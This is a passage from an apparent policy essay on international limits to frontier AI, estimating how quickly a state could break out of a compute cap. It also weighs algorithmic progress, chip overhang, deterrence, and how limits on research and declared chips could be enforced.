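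Being first may not make AI safe, either. Barnett and Scher argue that an American project racing for superintelligence would have to keep its lead, prevent theft, avoid a war and still control what it built. An American company that lost control of a superintelligence would endanger Americans as much as a Chinese company would. Supporters of a race need a lead long enough to use some of that time for safety work. Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead for this reason, and to give the US government more influence in international negotiations.

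Some critics also object that officials would abuse the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, attacked Amodei's proposals because they include detailed controls on AI but none on the officials who could shut it off. Freedom Bunker reports that he also expects large companies to write rules that keep out new competitors. Other critics say chip tracking would lead to mass surveillance.

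Astral Codex Ten replies to the surveillance objection by comparing Plan A's chip rules with American controls on addictive medicines. Factories and pharmacies register with the government, accept inspections and keep records, and few people consider this a dictatorship. The comparison works better for chips than for MIRI's restrictions on research, which could involve tracking where individual scientists work. Le Pogam's concern about officials is harder to dismiss, but some rules leave them less discretion than others. On this point, AI Futures Project prefers a limit on computing shares to case-by-case judgements of risk, because a government could not easily punish a company it disliked with a limit that applied equally to every company.

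Some opponents doubt that limits would work even if governments applied them honestly. Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that nuclear inspectors can control rare materials and visible facilities, whereas the data, algorithms, chips and talent behind AI are spread across the world economy. Within a year of US restrictions on exports of advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for Huawei phones. When the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, the company said that rival systems could already reproduce the weakness that prompted the order.

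The National Institute for Public Policy similarly argues that treating AI as a weapon that states can count and cap is a category error, because AI is a general technology and countries are competing over chips, factories, talent and energy. But inspectors can count chips and factories, and most proposals for limits rely on those counts. The SMIC case supports only part of Amir's argument. The export controls did not stop China from making better chips, but China still has far less computing power than the United States.

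With no limits, a determined state would not need to break out. It could buy chips, automate its research and train the largest model it could afford, and other states would have no agreed right to know about it. Opponents of limits would rely mainly on staying ahead of rivals. Amir would add restraints that benefit a country even if its rivals ignore them, such as requiring a human to authorise any use of lethal force and keeping a direct line open between governments in a crisis. Militaries have their own reasons to prevent a machine from starting a war by mistake. These restraints would make some uses of AI less dangerous but would not slow the development of more capable models.

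## How long a breakout would take

A state that already had a million H100-equivalents, the data and a trained staff could repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025 in about 12 days. The same run would take more than three years with 10,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate depends most on the number of chips, but a state without the methods or data would also need time to obtain them.

### Building the estimate

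Breakout time is the sum of three stages:

breakout time = preparation + training run + post-training and testing

During preparation, the state installs chips, recruits people, collects data and works out its methods. Different teams can do these jobs at the same time, so preparation lasts as long as the slowest of them. The length of the training run comes from a division:

training run = FLOP required ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

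If H100-equivalents achieve half of their 990 trillion operations a second, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP works out as follows:

9.9 × 10^14 × 0.5 × 86,400 ≈ 4.28 × 10^19 FLOP per chip per day

5 × 10^26 ÷ (4.28 × 10^19) ≈ 11.7 million chip-days

| H100-equivalents | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |
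| 100,000 | 6 hours | 117 days |
| 1,000,000 | 34 minutes | 12 days |

MIRI's figure of two years for the smaller run on 16 chips assumes faster 8-bit arithmetic. But 50 percent utilization is generous, and at the 25 percent assumed earlier for GPT-4, every duration in the table would double. A million chips would probably also be spread over several sites, and they might spend even more time waiting for data to travel between sites.

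Nobody would attempt the runs with the longest times in the table. A group of 10,000 chips, for example, would barely finish the larger run before the chips needed replacing.

### What a legal stockpile removes

There is no formula for the length of the other two stages. Suppose that installing 100,000 chips in a new data centre takes 24 months, developing the methods takes 12, collecting the data takes 6, and post-training and testing take 2. These figures are invented and the real ones could be very different, but they show how each kind of permitted preparation would shorten a breakout to 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

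| Already in place | Preparation left | Training run | Post-training and testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 months | 4 months | 2 months | 30 months |
| Data and methods | 24 months | 4 months | 2 months | 30 months |
| 100,000 chips | 12 months | 4 months | 2 months | 18 months |
| 100,000 chips, data and methods | None | 4 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| 1,000,000 chips, data and methods | None | 12 days | 2 months | About 2.5 months |

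Having the data and methods ready saves the state no time if it has no chips, because its researchers could finish both while the data centre was being built. If it already has 100,000 chips, the same preparation saves a year. An agreement that strictly limited chips could therefore be less strict about data and methods, at least while chips remained the slowest part.

A large legal stockpile removes the longest step in preparation and also shortens the run. In the last row, post-training and testing take most of the time, and ten million chips would save only about ten more days. The governments in the earlier example needed nine months to detect a violation, agree on its meaning and respond. A state with a million chips and everything else ready would finish more than six months before they responded. Its breakout time would also be far shorter than the two-to-three-year target in the September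 pause proposal.

Ordinary business would keep such a stockpile ready, with the chips already connected and cooled.

### How many FLOP are enough

The example uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP because companies have carried out runs of about that size. But governments would want to prevent a dangerous model, and nobody knows how much computation it would take to train one. The length of the run is proportional to the computation required, so 100,000 chips would need 12 days instead of 117 if a tenth as much were enough, and more than three years if it took ten times as much.

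FLOP counts for existing models narrow this range only a little. MIRI lists two models that were close to the frontier in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. A thousand H100-equivalents could repeat the gpt-oss-120B run in less than four months. Other companies used a hundred times as much computation on their largest runs, so the amount a state needs depends heavily on its methods and data.

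The newest models may have no reliable public estimates. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that data on training computation have been scarce since 2024. Companies also publish little about how much a model gains from additional reinforcement learning. A government that relied on public figures could therefore misjudge the size of its rival's last training run as well as its next one.

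### The model a state starts from

The calculation so far assumes that the state trains a model from scratch, but the state could build on the best model it already has. If that model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the state could simply continue until the total reached 5 × 10^26, the remaining 2 × 10^26 would take 100,000 chips about 47 days instead of 117. The saving could be smaller because an old model may not improve as much as a new design would.

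A cap on new training therefore does not fix where a breakout would start. MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training addresses this, but a thousand hidden chips would reach that limit in a little over two days and could then exceed it.

Anyone attempting a breakout can at least start from the best open-weight model, so breakout time also depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. The September pause proposal did not explain its estimate of six to eight months.

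Published comparisons of closed and open-weight models mostly measure the gap in scores. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 3.3 percent in March 2026, up from 0.5 percent in August 2024. The report draws on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. If the percentage refers to Arena's ratings, the lead was about 48 points, and voters would have preferred the closed model about 57 percent of the time.

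The gap looks larger on harder work. In September 2026, the two leading closed models scored 53 points on the index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The two best open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored above the third-best's 42 points but below the 47 points of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. Open-weight models therefore lag by at least two months on this index, which is consistent with six to eight months but does not confirm it.

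Neither comparison measures how much a model would help a state build a better one. People may like an open model's answers almost as much as a closed model's even if the open model is much worse at running experiments, which matters more for a breakout.

### How far AI speeds up its own development

AI models may also shorten preparation by helping with research, but benchmarks can't show by how much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

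In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4 the model "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic did not find full autonomy in any area it measured.

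Anthropic based these ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may be unreliable judges of AI's work. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, which may allow them to check more of this in future.

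Even an accurate index of this kind would not say how much faster research had become. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ k)

Here p is the share of total time that the sped-up part originally took, and k is how many times as fast that part becomes. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The other tasks are probably getting faster too, since AI helps with most of them. But if 10 percent of the work stayed at its old speed, AI would have to make the other 90 percent go nine times as fast for research overall to go five times as fast.

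Anthropic has already run into this limit. Claude writes so much of the company's code that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

A one-time speed-up would shorten breakout by a fixed proportion. Governments would have more trouble if each improvement made the next one come sooner, because then any estimate of breakout time would soon be out of date. Cunningham and colleagues calculate when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in the number of researchers or chips. In their model, better methods make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and that effort produces better methods. The acceleration sustains itself if:

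return to research × research gained from capability × capability gained from better methods > 1

Each of these numbers is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because research effort has grown about threefold a year and methods have improved at about the same rate. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, and use existing models to estimate the last number at 6.5. The middle number must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent.

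They compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is:

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or 9 percent per point

The engineers would have had to become about ten times as productive to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even four times is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported a gain of between 1.4 and 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point.

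The conclusion is sensitive to the other numbers, though. The paper cites a recent estimate that methods improve tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. If only that figure changed, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below Anthropic's 9 percent. The effect of AI on research is probably also growing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

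An acceleration could still stop after it began. AI might improve some methods but not others, and the unimproved ones would then limit the whole system. Some improvements are also limited in size. If software already gets 50 percent of a chip's maximum speed, perfect software could only double that speed, and the 12-day run would still take six days.

AI might also get better at easily checked tasks, such as optimising code, without improving much at the broader abilities a dangerous model would need. In that case, research would speed up well before the danger began to grow faster.

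*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model and also separates fast progress from progress that feeds on itself. More productive researchers can speed up development without making it self-amplifying. Once research is fast enough, the length of each development cycle becomes the limit. The paper also finds that when organisations share their improvements, progress across the field can become self-amplifying even if no organisation could achieve this alone. A state breaking out in secret might therefore progress more slowly than the AI industry did before the agreement, especially if other countries had stopped publishing.

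AI can affect breakout time before it does all the research. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report partly for overlooking how much research might accelerate before full automation.

### What a twofold or fivefold speed-up would change

The earlier example shows which stages would become shorter. Suppose AI speeds up research on methods and half of post-training and testing, and the other half is spent waiting for the chips. The next table gives total breakout times in months, again for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

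| Already in place | No speed-up | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data but no chips | 30 | 29 | 29 |
| 100,000 chips and data | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 chips and data | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 chips, data and methods | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Faster research matters most to a state that has chips but still has to work out its methods. It hardly helps a state without chips, because better research software does little to speed up construction or the supply of lithography machines. It also makes little difference to a state that finished its research before breaking out.

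The run takes the same time in every row because the FLOP required, the number of chips and their speed don't change. In practice, research would probably reduce the FLOP required. If research cut it to a third each year, the 117-day run would take 39 days after one year, or 13 days if research went twice as fast.

But those savings might appear only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that methods have improved faster at large scales than at small ones, and give an extreme illustration:

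capability = the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T

A is the efficiency of the methods and T is the computation used in training. Once A exceeds T, better methods add nothing until T grows too. If real development worked this way, research under a low training cap would seem to have stopped producing results, and the improvements would show up only when someone did a much larger training run.

A fivefold speed-up in research is also harder to achieve than a fivefold increase in the code that people and AI write. Experiments need chips, and studies have not established how well additional researchers, human or AI, can make up for a shortage of computing. If they can't, a state with 100,000 chips might gain far less from AI researchers than the table indicates.

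Forecasters surveyed by METR in August 2025 did not expect an acceleration on this scale soon. Experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that the growth rate of effective computation, which combines growth in computing with improvements in methods, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8 percent. Those forecasts came before most of the evidence from 2026.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

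Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much computation they used to train each new model, including post-training. Governments could then estimate how long a state would take to repeat the latest runs, although they still would not know whether a dangerous model would need more computation.

The paper also recommends that companies publish how much of their research budget goes to staff, to experiments and to running AI models that do research. No public data exist on the share spent running these models. A rapid rise in that share would be an early sign that AI was taking over research, and it would be more informative than the number of agents a company runs. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once in August 2026, according to Mint, but that figure counts an agent that corrects a line of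 code the same as one that designs an experiment.

Companies could test whether staff or chips limit research by giving randomly chosen teams more people or more computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues admit this would be expensive. A cheaper method is to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost as much as doubling both, AI researchers could shorten a breakout considerably without any more chips.

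Surveys are weaker evidence, however. METR found problems with the sample size, wording and framing of the survey in Anthropic's risk report, and METR's own research has shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. A company could get more convincing evidence from a randomised trial that gave some researchers its newest model and others the previous one, then measured how much more the first group achieved. This would directly estimate the research gained from each ECI point, which is the least certain number in the calculation.

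Governments could also time some of the stages whose lengths are invented in the example. Inspectors could measure how long a company took to move 100,000 chips from serving customers to a permitted training run, or how long a newly built data centre took to reach full speed. They could also record how many weeks passed between the end of pre-training and the first useful version of a model. For a state that already had its chips and methods, those weeks could make up most of the breakout time.

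## Whether research and chip building can be left free

The breakout times in the previous section assume that a dangerous model takes a fixed amount of computation to train. If research stays legal, that amount will fall. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early proposal to give one international body exclusive control of frontier AI, conceded that better methods might make a compute threshold unworkable. People who would restrict only the final step expect to have time to adjust the threshold, but those who would restrict more doubt it. They also worry about what states could do with the chips and methods they had legally accumulated.

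### How fast the computation needed is falling

Researchers measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If one year's best method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain test score and the next year's needs 2 × 10^24, methods have improved fivefold. Researchers have to infer the rate from models that companies built for other reasons, because nobody retrains the same model every year to measure it.

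Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. They separated the effect of larger training runs from the effect of better methods, and estimated that the computation needed halved about every 8 months:

2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8 times a year

The paper's 95 percent interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to improvement by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. MIRI's threefold rate comes from this paper. The data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, so they miss the later gains from reinforcement learning.

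Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a wider range of tests. They combined 38 benchmarks to give each of 179 models a single capability score. They then looked at three generations of Llama, Meta's open-weight models. Models within a generation share the same methods and data but differ in size, so comparing them shows how much capability extra computation buys:

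capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k is the return to computation and b is the quality of the methods. The average k was 0.168, and among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6 times a year

The result depends heavily on k. The first two generations of Llama give rates of 5x and 4x a year, but the third gives 20x. With statistical error, the range is 1x (no progress) to 50x.

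A third estimate, from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025), is much higher. It measures the yearly fall in the computation other developers need to match an existing capability. For each score on a benchmark index, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model. The average fall, weighted by his confidence in each line, was about 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold.

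The individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which led one critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* to call the method unreliable. Newer models may also score well partly because developers tuned them to the benchmarks. Taking Scher's data at face value, the same critic still predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the following year for one score. Scher expected a 20-fold fall, with an 80 percent chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

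Most other estimates are closer to the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 3x a year and a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's Amodei.

The next table shows how these rates would affect a forbidden project that needs 100,000 chips today, if the project's duration and the chips themselves stay the same.

| Yearly fall in computation | Until 10,000 chips are enough | Until 1,000 are enough | Until 16 are enough |
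|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 4 years | 8 years |
| 6 times | 15 months | 2.6 years | 5 years |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months | 3 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months | 2 years |

MIRI thinks inspectors could probably find 10,000 chips but is unsure about 1,000. Governments would have four years before the project shrank to that size at the lowest rate, and about one year at the highest. Ratifying a lower limit might take them a year too.

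To give the same protection, the threshold would have to fall just as fast. If it fell 60-fold each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would be down to about 3 × 10^20 FLOP after two years. On MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, a single H100 could do that much training in three or four days.

The highest rate probably does not apply to a model that nobody has built yet. Catching up is quick partly because developers can train a small model on a larger one's output and know that the goal is achievable. If every other state kept to the cap, a cheater trying to go beyond today's best models would have no stronger model to copy. But the faster rates would be more relevant if the agreement were meant to prevent capabilities that existing models already have, especially if those models are open-weight.

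### Whether research needs large training runs

All these estimates come from years when the largest training runs of notable models grew about fourfold a year. A cap would end that growth. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that algorithmic progress might then slow considerably, because the most valuable improvements save more computation in large runs than in small ones.

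They tested this by removing improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements cut the computation needed by less than half. They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation to match the transformer in small runs and 29 times as much in larger ones. Extending the trend to the largest runs of 2017 gives a factor of 77.

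If the compute saving from the transformer grows with the size of the training run, no single number describes it, which may help explain why estimates differ so much. MIRI quotes a 7.2-fold saving from the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a figure of 60 to the same paper.

By extrapolation, the researchers attribute 88 percent of the improvement they can account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better rule for dividing computation between model size and data. At the smallest scales, all the improvements from 2012 to 2023 reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 100, compared with the 2024 paper's estimate of 22,000. But the largest models in the study had only about 29 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the study leaves out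 reinforcement learning.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is less reassuring. It lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models, and estimates how much computation each took to develop. Half could have been developed even if everyone had been limited to eight H100s and the amount of computation used to train GPT-2. On Belfield's figures, that amount is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of the level at which MIRI would start monitoring, so a group could have developed many of these methods without being inspected.

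The two findings are compatible because Barnett counts innovations, while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much computation each one saves. Researchers under a cap could keep inventing methods but would have trouble telling which worked at large scale, since some that looked useless in small tests might turn out to be valuable. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* goes further, arguing that most past innovations would never have happened without cheaper computing, because researchers found them by trial and error.

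Most of what is called algorithmic progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Developers can improve data by filtering it or by having existing models write more, and neither requires a training run that an agreement would forbid.

A cap on the size of training runs would probably slow algorithmic progress without stopping it. A high cap would slow it less, because developers could test new methods in larger runs. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, so governments that left research free would have to guess how often to lower the cap.

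### The argument about overhang

Chips and methods that accumulate under a cap form an overhang, which developers could use all at once when the cap ended. Some critics think this overhang makes a pause more dangerous than steady progress. Developers normally learn how each generation of models fails before they build a much larger one, but after a pause they might skip several generations.

Suppose the largest runs would have grown fourfold a year without a cap, and that companies keep buying chips at the same rate during a three-year pause. When the pause ends, they could attempt a run 64 times as large as the last legal one (4 × 4 × 4). They could also apply every method discovered in the meantime, including those that only help at large scale. In this extreme case, they would almost at once be where they would have been without the pause.

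The example assumes that the pause does not discourage anyone from buying chips or doing research. Companies would still want chips to serve customers, but they would have less reason to build clusters designed for training. If the number of chips stopped growing too, most of the 64-fold jump would disappear. While a pause lasts, it also keeps AI less advanced than it would have been, even if progress is very fast afterwards. Someone who wants time to work on safety might accept a jump in return for three extra years.

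One researcher looked for overhang in other technologies and found it uncommon. The best example was the land speed record, which stood at 394 miles per hour from 1947 until the early 1960s, when drivers began using jet engines developed for aircraft. The record reached 600 by the end of 1965, then took another 18 years to rise by 33 more. Few people put much effort into that record, so it is weak evidence about an industry spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

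The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a closer comparison, because rival powers agreed to limit something they all wanted. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy scrapped battleships, largely stopped building new ones and limited the size of any they built later. But the treaty placed no limits on aircraft design, which improved greatly over the next two decades. It also let the United States turn two unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them. Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan left the treaty system in 1936.

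Believers in overhang point out that the United States entered the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and added more than twenty by 1945, all carrying aircraft far better than those of 1922. Sceptics reply that the war caused the building boom and that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan. Figures for the total tonnage of each navy do not resolve the disagreement. One set seems to show a jump for the United States and perhaps Italy but not for the other powers, and some of its numbers are wrong by a factor of about ten.

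The naval case is stronger evidence for substitution than for overhang. Navies put money and talent into whatever the treaty did not restrict, and this changed which weapons mattered. AI developers under a cap on pre-training would have similar reasons to concentrate on post-training, data and chip design.

### Whether a permitted reserve deters cheating

Reserves of chips and researchers may deter cheating, since a cheater's rivals could follow quickly, but these reserves also let every state start a race at short notice.

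The economist Thomas Schelling discussed a similar problem in the 1960s, when governments were talking about complete nuclear disarmament. Countries that gave up their bombs would still know how to build them, so a crisis could turn into a race to rearm. He argued that disarmament would last only if falling behind in that race was not disastrous. Governments could then investigate an ambiguous report of cheating without panicking.

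A small example shows why this matters. Suppose a government values a working agreement at 100. It values breaking out alone at 60, racing at the same time as its rival at 30, and being left behind at 20. If q is the chance that the rival is already breaking out, the government does better to keep the agreement when:

100 × (1 − q) + 20 × q > 60 × (1 − q) + 30 × q

This holds as long as q is below 80 percent. If a lead is decisive, so that breaking out alone is worth 90 and being left behind is worth nothing, the limit falls to 25 percent. The government still prefers the agreement to any other outcome, but a moderately worrying intelligence report could now make it race. The numbers are invented, and real governments do not calculate this way, but the effect does not depend on the exact values.

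Larger chip reserves can make a lead more decisive. Suppose a rival needs two months to detect a forbidden run. If the run lasts 117 days, as it would with 100,000 chips in the earlier example, the rival detects it about halfway through and can still negotiate, threaten or start its own. With a million chips, the run lasts 12 days and ends long before the rival notices. The cheater's lead is two months in both cases, but in the second it already has the finished model by the time the rival notices, and that model might speed up its research during those two months.

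Unequal reserves cause a further problem. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, so a run that took American companies 12 days would take Chinese ones more than six months. The threat to resume would deter China much more than the United States, and China would have good reason to build up its own reserve before signing. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips and hide them. Equal ceilings would help, but the United States would have to give up an advantage it has already paid for. The naval treaty instead set unequal shares, allowing Japan three-fifths of the British and American tonnage in battleships. Japanese nationalists resented this, and it contributed to Japan's withdrawal.

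Some countries have had the means to build nuclear weapons quickly for decades. Japan keeps about eight tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, enough for roughly a thousand bombs by the IAEA's standard measure. It has not built a bomb, and its neighbours have not attacked it. But inspectors monitor the plutonium, the United States has promised to defend Japan, and a first bomb would not let Japan dominate a country such as China, which already has hundreds. If the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, a state with the chips and research to build it quickly would be much more tempted to do so.

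The First World War shows the opposite danger. In July 1914 the European powers had large reserve armies and railway timetables for moving them to the front. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could finish mobilising. When Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, German commanders thought every day of delay made their plan less likely to work, and Germany declared war two days later. The reserves did not deter anyone, partly because the side that moved first expected to gain so much.

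Whether an AI reserve would work more like Japan's plutonium or the armies of 1914 depends mainly on how much a short lead is worth, which experts disagree about. Governments can influence the other conditions. Limits on chip production, such as those in MIRI's draft, would keep reserves from growing so large that a forbidden run took only days. Faster detection would reduce the advantage of moving first.

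### What counts as the final step

States that want to ban only the final step have to agree on what that step is. This was easier when most of a model's capability came from one long pre-training run. Now a state could stay below a cap on pre-training and recover some of the lost capability through post-training and longer inference.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift from conventional models to reasoning models improved performance by as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation would. A reasoning model trained at a cap of 10^24 FLOP might therefore perform like a conventional model trained with 10^25, although it would cost more to use. A separate limit on post-training, like MIRI's, closes part of this gap but does not limit inference.

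Training on a larger model's output creates another gap. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that small models can match larger ones this way, so a developer could stay under a threshold and still gain from runs far above it. To address this, Aguirre's accounting rule adds the large model's computation to the small model's total. An inspector would then need to know where all the training data came from, which a developer could hide more easily than a data centre.

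Automated research is the hardest case, because it involves no large training run at all. Imagine 1,000 copies of a model that uses 100 billion weights to produce each token. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a token takes about 2 × 10^11 operations. If each copy produces 50 tokens a second:

2 × 10^11 × 50 × 1,000 = 10^16 FLOP per second

10^16 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year

This is less than a third of MIRI's cap on training, and about 40 H100s running at 25 percent efficiency could supply it. The copies would need more chips for their experiments. But if they were good enough at research, a year of their work might reduce the size of the forbidden run by more than a year of human work would.

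Barnett responds by widening what a ban should prevent. In his 2026 paper, a system also counts as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could substantially help to build a harmful successor, or if someone could modify it to do so. The ban would then forbid a much earlier step, training the first model able to automate AI research. Once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor inference too. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so governments would have far more places to check.

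Governments could do this by checking the chips for forbidden kinds of work or by allowing them to run only approved models. Barnett thinks either method might be prohibitively difficult. He adds that longer inference might still be dangerous only on a large cluster, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

The wider definition is harder to verify than a FLOP cap. Inspectors can add up FLOP, but they would need to test a model to find out whether it could substantially help with research, and developers would dispute the results. Some governments might conclude from Anthropic's rating of Claude's share in its research that the forbidden step had already happened, and others that it was years away. A FLOP cap set well below existing models would avoid this argument, but it would also forbid many runs that are probably harmless.

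### Drawing and enforcing limits on research

If methods improve as fast as these estimates suggest, a cap alone will eventually fail. Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That seems too strong for the lowest estimates. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would still need about 76,000 after three months and 33,000 after a year. If they become 60 times as efficient each year, it would need fewer than 2,000 after a year.

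Limits on research would not have to be perfect to be useful. If they slowed efficiency gains from sixfold to twofold a year, it would take 40 months instead of 15 before the same project needed only 10,000 chips.

The version of MIRI's treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further than the full draft and forbids all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and any work that makes frontier models more efficient to run. A broad rule leaves less room for argument about individual projects, but it would also stop harmless work, such as making an existing chatbot cheaper to run.

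Officials could also judge research by its purpose. Researchers might have to name a specific task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, and show that their system relies on knowledge of that subject. Officials could forbid any system that worked equally well on an unrelated problem. But people discovered how general the transformer was only by trying it on tasks other than translation, so a test of this kind might identify the next such invention only after its inventors had published it.

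Companies and universities would constantly press whoever made these decisions to permit more. A committee could gradually give way while claiming to enforce the same rule, and outsiders would struggle to notice because judging each case takes expert knowledge. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* also cites concerns about innovation and doubts about governments' capacity to oversee research.

Controls on research have a mixed record. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California voluntarily agreed not to do certain recombinant DNA experiments, including cloning genes from highly dangerous microbes. They agreed partly because they feared accidents in their own laboratories, but many AI researchers do not believe their work is that dangerous.

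Cryptography is a less encouraging case. The American government treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules until 1996, and over the decades it issued hundreds of secrecy orders on cryptography patents. Strong encryption spread anyway. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, an encryption program that soon circulated around the world on the internet. New AI methods would be just as easy to copy, although anyone using them to build a frontier model would still need chips.

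A secret government programme would be harder to stop than an individual programmer who broke the rules. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then built a programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian institutes. Western governments had suspicions but learned its full extent only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. MIRI's treaty would include inspections, which that convention lacked. But Barnett warns that a state unwilling to open its military data centres might also refuse access to classified research, even if it had nothing to hide. Researchers could also move to countries that did not cooperate.

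He thinks that because there are few leading researchers, other countries would notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. Something like this happened in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov realised that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A research ban would weaken this clue, since law-abiding researchers would stop publishing too. Inspectors would have to rely more on interviews, employment records and whistleblowers.

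MIRI proposes checking the code for permitted training runs. This could catch developers who break the research rules but still apply for permission to train. However, a state planning a breakout would save its best methods for an undeclared run.

All of these measures rely on people doing the research. If AI models could do most of it, a government might know where every leading scientist worked and still miss a project run by a few engineers using a small cluster of chips. Enforcing limits on research would then depend on whether inspectors could tell what those chips were doing.

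## Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors who could enter a data centre could count its chips within days. Finding out what the chips had computed would be much harder, because the same hardware can train a model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, divides the problem into four questions. Did the site do its declared work as the operator described? Did that work comply with the rules? Did the site do anything else? Does the country have other sites that it has not declared? Inspectors at a declared site can help answer the first three.

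### How much chip time inspectors must explain

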